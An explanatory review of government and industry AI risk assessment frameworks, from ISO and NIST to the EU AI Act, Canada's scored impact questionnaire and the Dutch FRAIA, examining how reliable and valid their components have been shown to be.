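# AI risk assessment frameworks from government and industry, and which of their components have been validated

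## What a risk assessment does and what it means to validate one

An AI risk assessment is a structured judgement about what harm an AI system could do, to whom, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Organisations use these assessments to decide whether to build, buy or release a system and what safeguards it needs, and some are legally required to carry them out. Governments, standards bodies and companies have published dozens of assessment schemes. People who design new ones usually combine parts of older ones, such as a questionnaire from one and a severity scale from another, so they need to know which parts have been shown to work. Finding out requires a definition of what an assessment should do, which comes from risk management, and a way to check whether it does it, which comes mostly from the theory of psychological and educational testing.

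Standards define risk in different ways. The usual starting point is *Risk management* (2018), a set of guidelines, numbered ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. Safety engineers use a narrower definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the probability and severity of harm to people. A system can pose a risk under one definition but not the other. For example, a hiring program that rejects qualified older applicants harms them, but it may not threaten any of the employer's objectives as long as nobody finds out. ISO does ask organisations to consider the views of the people affected, but the objectives are still the organisation's own. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give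 priority to the safety definition for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. They also note that most AI-specific risk standards predate these models and address narrower systems.

### The stages of risk management

Ziosi and colleagues find that most standards share five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. For example, a city that wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing benefit could assess the chatbot's risks by following these stages.

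Planning starts from the city's aims, its legal duties, the views of residents and a description of the system, and produces a scope and a set of criteria. The scope might state that the chatbot explains the rules but never decides a claim, and that its users include people who write poor English. The criteria state how much risk of each type the city will accept. For example, they might allow no more than one answer in ten thousand to cause someone to miss a payment. ISO also recommends that the criteria cover how the assessors will measure likelihood and how they will treat several risks that occur together.

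Once the scope is set, the assessors list the risks, recording a source, an event and its consequences for each. For example, the chatbot might invent a deadline or reveal one tenant's details to another, or residents might stop phoning the office whose staff used to catch mistakes. ISO also asks for risks whose sources are outside the organisation's control, so a change that the model's supplier makes overnight belongs on the list. Omissions matter because the analysts estimate only the listed risks in the next stage.

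Analysis estimates how likely each event on the list is and how bad its consequences would be, given the controls already in place. A control is any measure that changes a risk, and ISO warns in a note to its definition that controls may not have the effect people assume. If the city relies on a clerk to check difficult answers and the clerk approves all of them, the estimate should reflect that. ISO says that very uncertain events are hard to quantify and suggests combining techniques for those with severe consequences. It also says that bias and differences of opinion among the analysts influence the result, and asks organisations to record them and tell the decision makers.

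In the evaluation stage, the assessors compare these estimates with the criteria from the planning stage. They then decide whether to do nothing more, consider treatment, analyse further, keep the existing controls or reconsider the objectives. ISO says the outcome should then be "validated at appropriate levels of the organization", which seems to mean that managers approve it. In science, validating a result instead means gathering evidence that it should be believed.

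The last stage produces a plan for dealing with the unacceptable risks and a record of the risk that will remain. ISO calls this stage treatment, and its options include dropping the activity, removing the source of the risk, making the event less likely or less harmful, buying insurance and knowingly keeping the risk. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the word "mitigation" because they count only measures that reduce harm. Insurance would compensate the city but would not help the tenant who missed a payment. Treatment can also fail or create new risks, so the city has to check its effect and repeat the process if necessary. ISO describes the whole process as iterative, with monitoring, consultation and record-keeping throughout. It uses the term "risk assessment" only for identification, analysis and evaluation.

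### Frameworks, tools and components

A framework is a published scheme that sets out which of these steps an organisation should take. ISO 31000 is a framework for risks of any kind, and ISO/IEC 23894 is a counterpart for AI. A tool is a concrete instrument that an assessor completes or runs, and neither standard provides one. The assessor is whoever applies the tool, and can be a person, a team or a program. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes a tool for testing mental health chatbots. Its assessors are language models acting as judges, which rate simulated conversations for safety using a rubric, a fixed set of questions with rules for answering them. The rubric is a component because another designer could reuse it in a different tool.

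### Reliability

Reliability is the extent to which different assessors, or the same assessor on two occasions, get the same result for the same system. The obvious measure is the percentage of cases on which two assessors agree, but some of that agreement is luck. Kappa is a statistic that takes the luck out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Suppose two assessors sort 100 AI systems into "high risk" and "low risk" and agree on 80. If each had tossed a fair coin for every system, they would have matched half the time (0.5 × 0.5 for "high" plus 0.5 × 0.5 for "low"). Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6.

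The corrected score depends heavily on how chance agreement is defined. Cohen's kappa, the most common version, replaces the fair coin with one weighted to match how often each assessor gives each answer. If the assessors still agree on 80 systems but each marks only 10 of the 100 as high risk, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to about −0.11. The low score is appropriate because all 80 matches are on "low", so the assessors have not agreed on a single high-risk system. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, note that kappa can be near zero despite 85% agreement when the cases are very similar. Reporting only the percentage hides this, and 26 of the 55 AI evaluation papers in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) report no chance-corrected agreement between raters.

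Small studies also give uncertain estimates of agreement. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of a baby's heartbeat as normal or abnormal. Kappa across the five is 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.67, so the true agreement could be poor or fairly good. One obstetrician calls 12 recordings abnormal, while the others call 6 to 9, and kappa rises to 0.75 without that obstetrician. A test of an AI risk tool with a handful of assessors and a couple of dozen systems could be just as imprecise and as sensitive to one assessor.

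When the scores are numbers, researchers often use an intraclass correlation instead, which is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored rather than from differences between assessors and random error. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) explains that when the value is below 0.5, assessor differences and random error account for more of the variation than real differences do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the same AI responses on mental health, and the intraclass correlation for a single rater was under 0.40 on every factor. It was lowest, at 0.087, for whether the AI kept to proper boundaries and gave ethical disclaimers. The experts disagreed in a consistent pattern because they held different views of what an AI should do in such a conversation,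 not because they were careless. Averaging their scores would have hidden that disagreement without resolving it.

Clinicians who used the *VERA-MH* rubric agreed much more, with a chance-corrected score of 0.77. They had calibrated their ratings beforehand, and the designers had narrowed the rubric's scope and arranged its questions as a flow. The two studies used different statistics and different material, so the gap between them is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the idea that assessors agree more when someone has decided in advance what they should look for. Agreement does not show that they were looking for the right things, which is a question of validity.

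### Validity

Validity is the extent to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a tool's result. This is close to the wording in the American Educational Research Association's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main professional reference on the subject, and it means that a tool can be called valid only for a stated use. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarizes how the concept developed. A test was at first considered valid for whatever it predicted. Psychologists then also asked whether it sampled its subject properly, and in 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity for attributes that no single outcome captures. Samuel Messick combined all of these into one concept in 1989. Lists of sub-types have kept growing, and *Position* (2025), which treats the evaluation of generative AI as a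 problem of social-science measurement, has seven. For risk tools, the three older types (criterion, content and construct validity) are enough if they are treated as kinds of evidence rather than rival definitions.

Content validity is the extent to which a tool covers what matters. To check it, evaluators list everything the tool ought to cover, and experts in the field compare its questions with that list. The check is quick because it doesn't require waiting for outcomes, but its quality depends on the experts, who may share the designer's blind spots.

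Criterion validity is the extent to which a result matches an independent outcome, called the criterion. For example, systems with high risk scores should go on to cause more recorded harm. Researchers can collect the outcome later, to test prediction, or at about the same time as the score. It is hard to find an outcome that is truly independent of the assessment. The *VERA-MH* paper uses the term "(criterion) validity" in discussing how well its automated judges match human clinicians, and the agreement is good, at 0.77 or more. But the clinicians used the same rubric as the judges, so if the rubric leaves out a way that a chatbot can hurt a patient, both will miss it and still agree. The figure supports using programs instead of clinicians as raters, but it isn't evidence that chatbots with poor ratings harm more people.

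AI risk scores are especially hard to check against records of harm. If the city withdraws its chatbot because of a high score, no harm follows, and the score looks like a false alarm in the records. Some of the harms people worry about most are also too rare or too new to have left records. So the criterion often has to be something easier to observe, such as the faults that a separate team finds without seeing the score.

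A tool has construct validity if it measures the attribute it is named for. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, contrasts arithmetic accuracy, which a test can measure directly, with intelligence, which it cannot. Doing well on an arithmetic test supports the claim that a model will work as a calculator but gives little support to the claim that it is intelligent. Stanford HAI reduces checking construct validity to comparing what someone claims with what they tested. "Risk", "trustworthiness" and "dangerous capability" are nearly always constructs.

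According to Messick, a measure of a construct can go wrong in two ways: it may leave out part of the construct, or its scores may depend on something else. When developers fill in a questionnaire about their own product, for example, the scores could easily depend on how well they write. The usual evidence against these faults is that scores correlate with other measures of the same construct, and much less with measures of different ones.

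### Usability and effectiveness

A valid tool can still fail to achieve its purpose. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) distinguish usability, how easily the intended users can apply a tool, from effectiveness, the extent to which using it causes the intended outcome. They studied published evaluations of 27 tools and found that most concerned usability. A researcher can test usability by watching an engineer use the tool. Testing effectiveness requires comparing the result with what would have happened otherwise, ideally by randomly assigning some teams to use the tool and others to go without. Berman and colleagues distinguish both from efficacy, which is whether a tool can work under ideal conditions. A laboratory session may show that one person can use a piece of software to find a biased dataset, but it doesn't show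 whether that person's colleagues would do anything about it under a deadline.

A hypothetical tool shows how an assessment can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose the city scores its AI systems with a single question: does the system handle personal data? Any two officials will give the same answer, so the tool is reliable, but it misses most of what could go wrong. The city adds forty questions, and a panel of experts agrees that they now cover the relevant risks. Two years later, the systems with high scores have caused no more recorded harm than the rest, perhaps because a missing privacy notice counts for as much as a wrongful eviction. The city changes the weights, and the scores begin to predict harm. An analyst then finds that they do so mostly by measuring how many people use each system, since heavily used systems have more incidents of every kind. After a correction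 the tool does measure risk, but it takes a statistician three weeks per system, and the caseworkers who have to fill it in give up. The city produces a one-hour version that is just as accurate and that the caseworkers like, but they complete it after the contract is signed, so it changes no decisions.

That last gap is familiar in criminal justice, where courts have used risk tools to inform decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on these tools, treats the accuracy of a tool's predictions and its effect on judges' decisions as separate questions. The evidence it gathers suggests that the tools' advice has so far had little or no effect on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions.

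### What counts as "validated in practice"

Here, a tool counts as "validated in practice" only if the kind of people who would use it at work have applied it to real AI systems in a study. Their results must also have been compared with something independent of the tool, such as recorded harm, the findings of investigators who have not seen the score, or the decisions of a similar group that worked without the tool.

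Each condition rules out a common shortcut. Designers who test their own tool have an advantage over later users because they know what every question was supposed to mean. Invented case descriptions contain the facts an assessor needs, but the files on a real system are often incomplete or written by its vendor. Agreement among users of one tool cannot reveal a fault in the tool itself. Evidence that falls short of the standard is still useful, especially when it is negative. If qualified assessors cannot agree on a score, that is enough reason to distrust it, even without outcome data.

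Wide adoption does not validate a tool. An organisation may adopt one because it is free, a customer asks for it or a competitor has it, whether or not it works. Adoption can also be hard to establish. Berman and colleagues had no direct figures on use, so they relied on signs such as academic citations and copies of the code, and they found no evidence of use for seven of their 27 tools.

Endorsement by experts or a standards body shows that informed people have read the text and found it sensible, which is some evidence, but at most evidence about its content. ISO reviewed its 2018 guidelines in 2023 and confirmed them as current, and a third edition is now in draft. Confirmation keeps the guidelines in circulation but does not show that organisations that follow them cause less harm than others. ISO leaves each organisation to measure how well its own arrangements perform.

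Legal force is the easiest of the three to mistake for proof, because a scheme written into law feels settled. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable (such as social scoring), high, limited and low. It imposes heavier duties at the higher levels, and companies that misclassify their systems may face significant penalties. Yet *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of how practitioners apply these rules, describes classification as "far from straightforward" and cites earlier analyses that found the logic complex and dependent on specialist knowledge. The Act can require a company to classify its system, but it can't ensure that two practitioners would put that system at the same level. Researchers can measure how often practitioners agree by giving several of them the same systems and comparing their answers.

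## The main frameworks and how much of them has been tested

Besides the AI Act, an organisation starting to assess AI systems is likely to encounter frameworks from a US standards agency, ISO, an EU expert group, Singapore, Microsoft and US bank regulators. Most of these are voluntary. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) divides such frameworks into descriptive and procedural ones. A descriptive framework gives general guidance, and each organisation has to devise its own questions, scales and tests. A procedural one provides steps that an assessor can follow, usually as a questionnaire. Researchers can test whether assessors who use the same questionnaire agree, but they can't run that test on a framework that leaves each organisation to write its own.

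### Frameworks that describe a process

In the United States, the usual reference is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023 for voluntary use by organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* divides the work into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), each with categories and subcategories. Govern covers matters such as accountability, staff and suppliers across the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to a single system. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a summary for software architects, describes Map as identifying a system's intended use, stakeholders and risks, Measure as choosing methods and tests to evaluate those risks, and Manage as deciding which risks come first and how to respond. For the city's housing-benefit chatbot, Map would produce a list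 of ways it could mislead tenants, Measure might produce an error rate on questions about deadlines, and Manage would end in a decision about release.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* comes with no form to fill in, scoring rule or pass mark, so each organisation decides what form the inputs and outputs take. A companion Playbook suggests actions. The online edition's section on effectiveness describes the benefits that users can expect, rather than evidence that the framework works. NIST's ARIA pilot tests AI applications rather than the framework.

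NIST adapts the framework to particular settings through documents called profiles. The profile for generative AI, from July 2024, lists twelve risks, including confident false statements and help with making weapons, and suggests actions to address them. A profile for critical infrastructure is at a much earlier stage. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note that NIST published in April, outlines what the profile should contain. Infrastructure operators would use the profile to tell developers and suppliers what they need from an AI system, such as predictable behaviour, or performance that declines gradually in bad conditions instead of collapsing. The note's examples include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own. Sheh and Stanley also ask readers for use cases, common points of confusion and gaps in existing guidance. The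 note is a plan, so it has no steps or questions that anyone could test.

ISO publishes three relevant standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, applies the ISO 31000 process to AI and adds a list of typical sources of risk. ISO/IEC 42001, from the same year, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI work. The requirements include assessing the organisation's risks and, separately, the effects of its systems on people and society. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on assessing those effects and includes an example template.

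All three are voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires them. Only ISO/IEC 42001 is written as requirements, so an outside auditor can certify an organisation against it. The certificate means the auditor found the required process in place. Each organisation sets its own risk criteria, so two certified companies could rate the same system differently without breaking the standard.

The EU's AI Act makes a similar process a legal requirement for high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to manage its risks throughout its life. The provider has to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for the intended use and foreseeable misuse. It then has to add safeguards and test the system against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand. The remaining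 risk has to be "acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical limit.

Article 27 requires some of the organisations that use these systems to carry out their own fundamental rights impact assessment. The requirement applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. Before first use, they have to describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it could affect and harm, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then have to notify the market surveillance authority. The city would have to do an assessment for a system that decided housing-benefit claims, but probably not for a chatbot that only explained the rules.

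Neither duty applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Until the rules apply, researchers have no mandatory assessments to study.

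US bank regulators have written the most detailed advice on checking whether a model works. The Federal Reserve's letter SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (17 April 2026), replaced SR 11-7 of 2011. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the guidance itself, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. This definition is closer to ISO's definition of risk than to the safety engineers', because a lending model that turns away good borrowers poses model risk only if the mistake costs money.

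Under the guidance, a bank keeps an inventory of its models and gives most attention to the material ones, which serve important purposes or strongly influence business decisions. Each model should face "effective challenge" from critics with the expertise to judge it, the independence to stay objective and the standing to get it changed. To validate a model, reviewers examine its design and assumptions, compare its outputs with actual outcomes (for a credit model, predicted defaults with real ones), and keep monitoring it as conditions change. The Federal Reserve adds that when a model depends heavily on expert judgement, comparing its outputs with outcomes helps to evaluate that judgement. The same check would suit an AI risk assessment, which also depends heavily on judgement.

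The guidance is not binding. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, although they still can for unsafe practices or violations of law. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and the OCC's announcement repeats the exclusion. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the regulators' request for information on those systems as planned. A bank that installs a customer-service chatbot built on generative AI therefore has to decide for itself how much of the guidance to apply.

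### Frameworks that come with a tool

An expert group appointed by the European Commission wrote ALTAI, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, and published the final version in July 2020 as a voluntary self-assessment. The assessor answers questions about a system on a website and gets a chart of the risk under each of the group's principles, such as fairness or privacy. Xia and colleagues found that, of the frameworks they studied, only ALTAI has later questions that can depend on earlier answers. This saves time, but two assessors who disagree on an early answer could then get different questions.

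Singapore launched AI Verify, which is also voluntary, in May 2022. It combines questions about a company's processes with software that tests the AI system for properties such as fairness and robustness, and it produces a report with no overall pass or fail. The software tests should give nearly the same results whoever runs them on the same system and data, while the answers to the process questions depend more on what the company chooses to report. Singapore's older Model AI Governance Framework, last revised in 2020, is general guidance without tests.

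Microsoft published its Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template in June 2022. The template is a form on which a product team describes a system's intended uses, the people it affects, and its possible benefits and harms. Microsoft also published a separate guide on how to fill it in. The template is company policy only at Microsoft, but anyone can copy it. The governments of Canada and the Netherlands have published similar questionnaires.

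### Which components recur

The table compares these frameworks by component. "Included" means the framework provides something an assessor can use directly, even if only a template or a list of categories. "Left to user" means the framework calls for the component but the organisation has to devise or arrange it. A dash means the component is absent or plays little part.

| Framework | Questionnaire | Risk rating | Risk list or categories | Tests of the system | Independent review | Monitoring in use |
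|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and profiles | – | Left to user | Included | Left to user | Left to user | Left to user |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | – | Left to user | Included | – | – | Left to user |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | – | Left to user | Included | Left to user | Left to user | Left to user |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Included | Left to user | Included | – | – | Left to user |
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Template from the EU's AI Office | Left to user | Left to user | Left to user | Some systems only | Left to user |
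| ALTAI | Included | Included | Included | Left to user | Left to user | Left to user |
| AI Verify | Included | – | Included | Included | – | Left to user |
| Microsoft's template | Included | – | Left to user | – | – | – |
| US bank guidance | – | Left to user | Left to user | Left to user | Left to user | Left to user |

Several frameworks include risk lists and questionnaires, so these are the easiest components to borrow. Six of the nine frameworks call for a rating of risk or impact but do not provide one that is ready to use, and only ALTAI calculates a result. Five call for tests of the system, but only AI Verify includes any. A company that says it follows NIST's framework may therefore be using a rating scale that one of its own staff invented, and evidence about another company's scale would not apply to it.

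For their mapping study, Xia and colleagues searched in November 2022 and selected 16 frameworks from governments, companies and non-profit organisations. They left out academic proposals because they wanted frameworks in practical use. Governments had issued nine, and ten were published or last updated in 2022. Thirteen were procedural, and all thirteen relied on questionnaires or checklists. Two of these were interactive websites, two were spreadsheets, two were templates and seven were published reports containing questions. Xia and colleagues concluded that the results depended mainly on the assessors' subjective answers, which their own beliefs and experience could bias.

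Only two of the 16 frameworks covered risks that safeguards themselves create or leave behind, and both did so briefly. The New South Wales framework covers them only with the question "Are there any residual risks?" Only five frameworks gave specific measures for reducing risk, and four did not cover risk reduction at all. Only five included contestability, which is people's ability to challenge a decision an AI system has made about them.

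The study is now out of date as an inventory. It covered a draft of NIST's framework, and at the time of its search the EU's AI Act was still a proposal and AI Verify was six months old. All three ISO standards came later. Developers of frontier AI now publish their own safety frameworks, and some US states have passed laws on safety reports and audits. The study's point about subjective answers still applies to most of the newer schemes, because they either provide another set of questions or leave the method to the user.

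Xia and colleagues compared the frameworks' contents but did not test them on AI systems. They wrote that it was unclear how well the frameworks assessed and reduced risk.

### How often developers test their tools

*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest count. It covers 226 tools for responsible AI, gathered from two academic databases and five earlier reviews, including checklists, documentation templates and software that measures bias. For 82 of them (36.3%), the documentation contained some evidence that the creators had checked the tool's usability or effectiveness. That leaves 144 without any, although the paper reports 151, which is inconsistent with its total.

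They defined evidence generously. A tool qualified if it had been piloted in a working organisation or reported in real use, but also if its creators had tested its code or illustrated it with a hypothetical case. A hypothetical case shows only how the tool is supposed to work, so many of the 82 tools would not meet the standard for "validated in practice", which requires use on real AI systems.

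Model cards, short documents that describe a machine-learning model's intended use and performance, illustrate the problem. Their creators meant them to serve affected communities as well as engineers. They count among the 82 because of two hypothetical case studies. Unlike those case studies, later research cited by Kuehnert and colleagues found that the cards' emphasis on accuracy led people to overlook other harms, including some that matter more to affected communities.

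The count could also be too low because it covers only evidence in a tool's own documentation, so a tool that outside researchers tested later still counts as untested. Kuehnert and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a busy organisation is unlikely to look for outside studies. That is a good reason to leave them out of a count of what users can easily learn about a tool, but less so if the question is whether anyone has tested it.

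The reliability of the count is also uncertain. Two of the researchers independently labelled a small sample, then labelled the remaining tools individually. For the sample, they report good agreement on which stage of development a tool addressed (0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa) and on whose work it addressed (0.82). They report no agreement figure for whether a tool had evidence behind it, the label that the 36.3% depends on.

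Most of the 82 tools with evidence are for technical work. Of these 82, 64 cover developers' work and only 8 address the communities that a system affects. Only 14 cover the stage at which an organisation decides whether to build an AI system, although a risk assessment might do the most good there. Two tools cover every stage from that decision to monitoring: an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, and a fairness checklist from Microsoft.

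Berman and colleagues looked at fewer tools and examined the evidence more closely. In late 2022 they found 243 candidates, narrowed them to 145, and chose 27, along with 37 publications that discussed evaluations of them. Because they chose the tools for variety, their figures describe those publications and are not estimates for all tools. The most common evaluation methods were workshops (nine publications), worked examples (seven) and follow-up surveys (seven). In a worked example, the creators demonstrate the tool themselves, often on a public dataset, so it doesn't test whether anyone else can use the tool.

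Many of the studies did involve participants, but often in conditions unlike those of a real job. Several research teams recruited only from their own large technology firm or relied on computer science students. Participants often worked alone, although most AI development is teamwork. One popular exercise used US census data from 1994.

Small studies of this sort can still uncover serious faults. In one usability study of interactive model cards, almost half of the participants could not correctly explain what a model did from the tool alone.

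Only four of the 37 publications discuss effectiveness directly. Two report "initial effectiveness", one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. A third credits its workshop guide with societal impact because it helps people explore ethical questions. The fourth cautions that user-focused measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed. A separate study of fairness software came closer to measuring an effect on decisions. It asked participants, both before and after they saw an analysis of a model's fairness, whether they would release the model. Their answers changed, but they were only saying what they would do in a hypothetical scenario.

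Both reviews offer reasons why testing is rare. Tool developers have little money or time for it, and software tools may change during a study. Kuehnert and colleagues also suggest that creators who are experts or consulted widely may not feel the need to test their tools, although consultation mainly improves a tool's coverage.

### What the counts mean for the official frameworks

Neither review measured how often official frameworks have been tested. Kuehnert and colleagues set out to study tools rather than frameworks. Berman and colleagues excluded 17 candidates because they were high-level frameworks, principles or guidelines, and their 27 tools include none of the nine frameworks in the table. These reviews therefore don't show that about a third of official frameworks have evidence behind them, or that none do.

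The larger review does include a few official documents. Its appendix lists ALTAI, the guide to Microsoft's impact assessment, Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework and the Government Accountability Office's framework as validated. That label can be based on anything from a hypothetical case to real use. For ALTAI, the expert group asked organisations to try a draft in 2019 and revised it using their feedback. Such feedback helps make questions clearer, but it does not show whether two assessors would get the same chart for the same system, or whether systems that do badly on the chart cause more harm.

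Still, the reviews are some guide to what to expect. If most creators of small, concrete tools have not checked whether the tools work, the issuers of broad frameworks have probably not done better, because a framework is harder to test. To find out whether NIST's framework reduces harm, researchers would have to compare organisations that adopted it with similar ones that did not. But the adopters might have been more careful to begin with, and each would have filled in the framework with its own scales and tests, so if they did better, it would be hard to tell whether the framework was the reason.

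Components are easier to study, and some of them were in use in other fields long before anyone applied them to AI.

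## Questionnaires that score a system's impact

An impact assessment for AI is a structured set of questions about whom a system could affect and how badly. When Canada introduced its Algorithmic Impact Assessment, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* pointed out that officials already used impact assessments to judge how a project might affect the environment, privacy or human rights. Some AI versions end with written answers, but Canada's adds up points for the answers and uses the total to assign the system one of four levels. The level determines which safeguards a federal department needs.

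### How Canada's questionnaire reaches a level

The questionnaire is part of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which has applied to new federal systems since April 2020. The directive covers software that makes or supports an administrative decision about someone. Examples in the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) include deciding who qualifies for a benefit, who may enter Canada and whom the public service hires. The department that wants the system fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publishes the second version.

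The current rules are in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026. There are 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, disadvantaged groups served, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who developed it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
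| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it learns in use | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, finances and the environment, and whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, checks for bias | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | Whom the department consulted and what it did with their comments | 4 | 10 |
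| De-risking and mitigation | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | | **41** | **77** |

The raw impact score falls by 15% if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, and otherwise stays the same. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, level II (moderate) 26% to 50%, level III (high) 51% to 75%, and level IV (very high) 76% and above.

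The 2023 text of the directive attaches these duties, among others, to the levels:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Notice that a system is in use | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Explanation of decisions | General, published | Given to anyone refused a benefit or service | Same as level II | Same as level II |
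| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A human decides | A human decides |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The consultation draft, the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), added a notice at level I and approval by a senior official at levels I and II, and kept the requirement for a human decision at levels III and IV. Peer review and human involvement still vary with the level, according to the Secretariat's current page.

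Suppose a department plans a system to decide disability claims, and its answers to the questionnaire add up to 98 of the 169 risk points, or 58%. That is level III, so a human has to make the final decision, and the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, has to approve the launch. But the department also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, which is above the 80% threshold (61.6 points) for a 15% deduction. The deduction lowers the risk score to 83.3 points, or 49.3%, which is level II. Under the 2023 duties, the system may then refuse claims without a human decision, and the deputy head no longer has to approve the launch. With one fewer mitigation point, the system would have stayed at level III.

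### What the cut-offs assume about the weights

Giving a department some credit for its safeguards is reasonable, but this rule does it oddly. The first 61 mitigation points have no effect, the 62nd triggers a deduction that can lower the system's level, and the last 15 add nothing. The deduction is also proportional to the raw score, so it removes the most points from the riskiest systems. A system with a raw score of 88% can fall from level IV to level III and no longer need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Some of the mitigation questions cover measures that the directive already requires at every level, such as a way to challenge a decision. A department can also earn the deduction without consulting anyone, because the mitigation questions that aren't about consultation are worth 67 points.

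Adding the points also assumes that a point is worth the same in every area. A system with the maximum for both decision type and impact, and no points elsewhere, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, and be placed in level II. A system with no points for decision type or impact but the maximum in the other four areas would score 64% and be placed in level III. Real systems are unlikely to be this lopsided, but adding the points still lets modest data needs offset severe effects on people, and data carries slightly more weight than impact. A designer could prevent that offset by setting a minimum level for any system with a severe and irreversible effect.

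The Secretariat's staff set each question's points by judging its significance relative to the other questions, according to Kaye's (2024) *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, a World Privacy Forum report based partly on an interview with two of the officials in charge. Using personal data, for example, adds points. The Secretariat describes the tool as based on best practices and on consultation inside and outside government. Neither account mentions comparing the scores with what later happened to the people affected. The line between levels II and III is therefore a policy choice, and nobody has shown that systems just above it do more harm than those just below it.

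The scale has also changed. In autumn 2024 the questionnaire had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so a score of 45% from then isn't quite equivalent to 45% today.

The rule for missing information is harder to defend. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but on risk questions it gives a department that knows little about its system a lower risk score than one that has investigated. In the example above, not knowing the answers to questions worth 14 points would have brought the system down to level II without any mitigation. The second assessment, just before launch, should fill some of these gaps, but others may remain if the department bought the system from a secretive vendor.

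### A questionnaire without a score

The Dutch government uses a questionnaire called the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which avoids these problems because it doesn't calculate a score. Researchers at Utrecht University developed it for the Ministry of the Interior in 2020 and 2021. A team with legal, technical and ethical knowledge works through its four parts. They discuss what the algorithm is for, what it is likely to achieve and which fundamental rights it could affect. Then they weigh the benefits against the effects on those rights and decide whether to use the algorithm, change it or drop it.

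In *FRAIA in action*, Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024) describe its purpose: "The FRAIA does not test; it facilitates." If the team concludes that an algorithm has a disproportionate effect on people's rights, the organisation has a reason to revise or stop it, but a favourable conclusion does not mean that the project should go ahead. Straatman and colleagues therefore consider the document insufficient as proof of compliance and worry that organisations will treat it as a box to tick.

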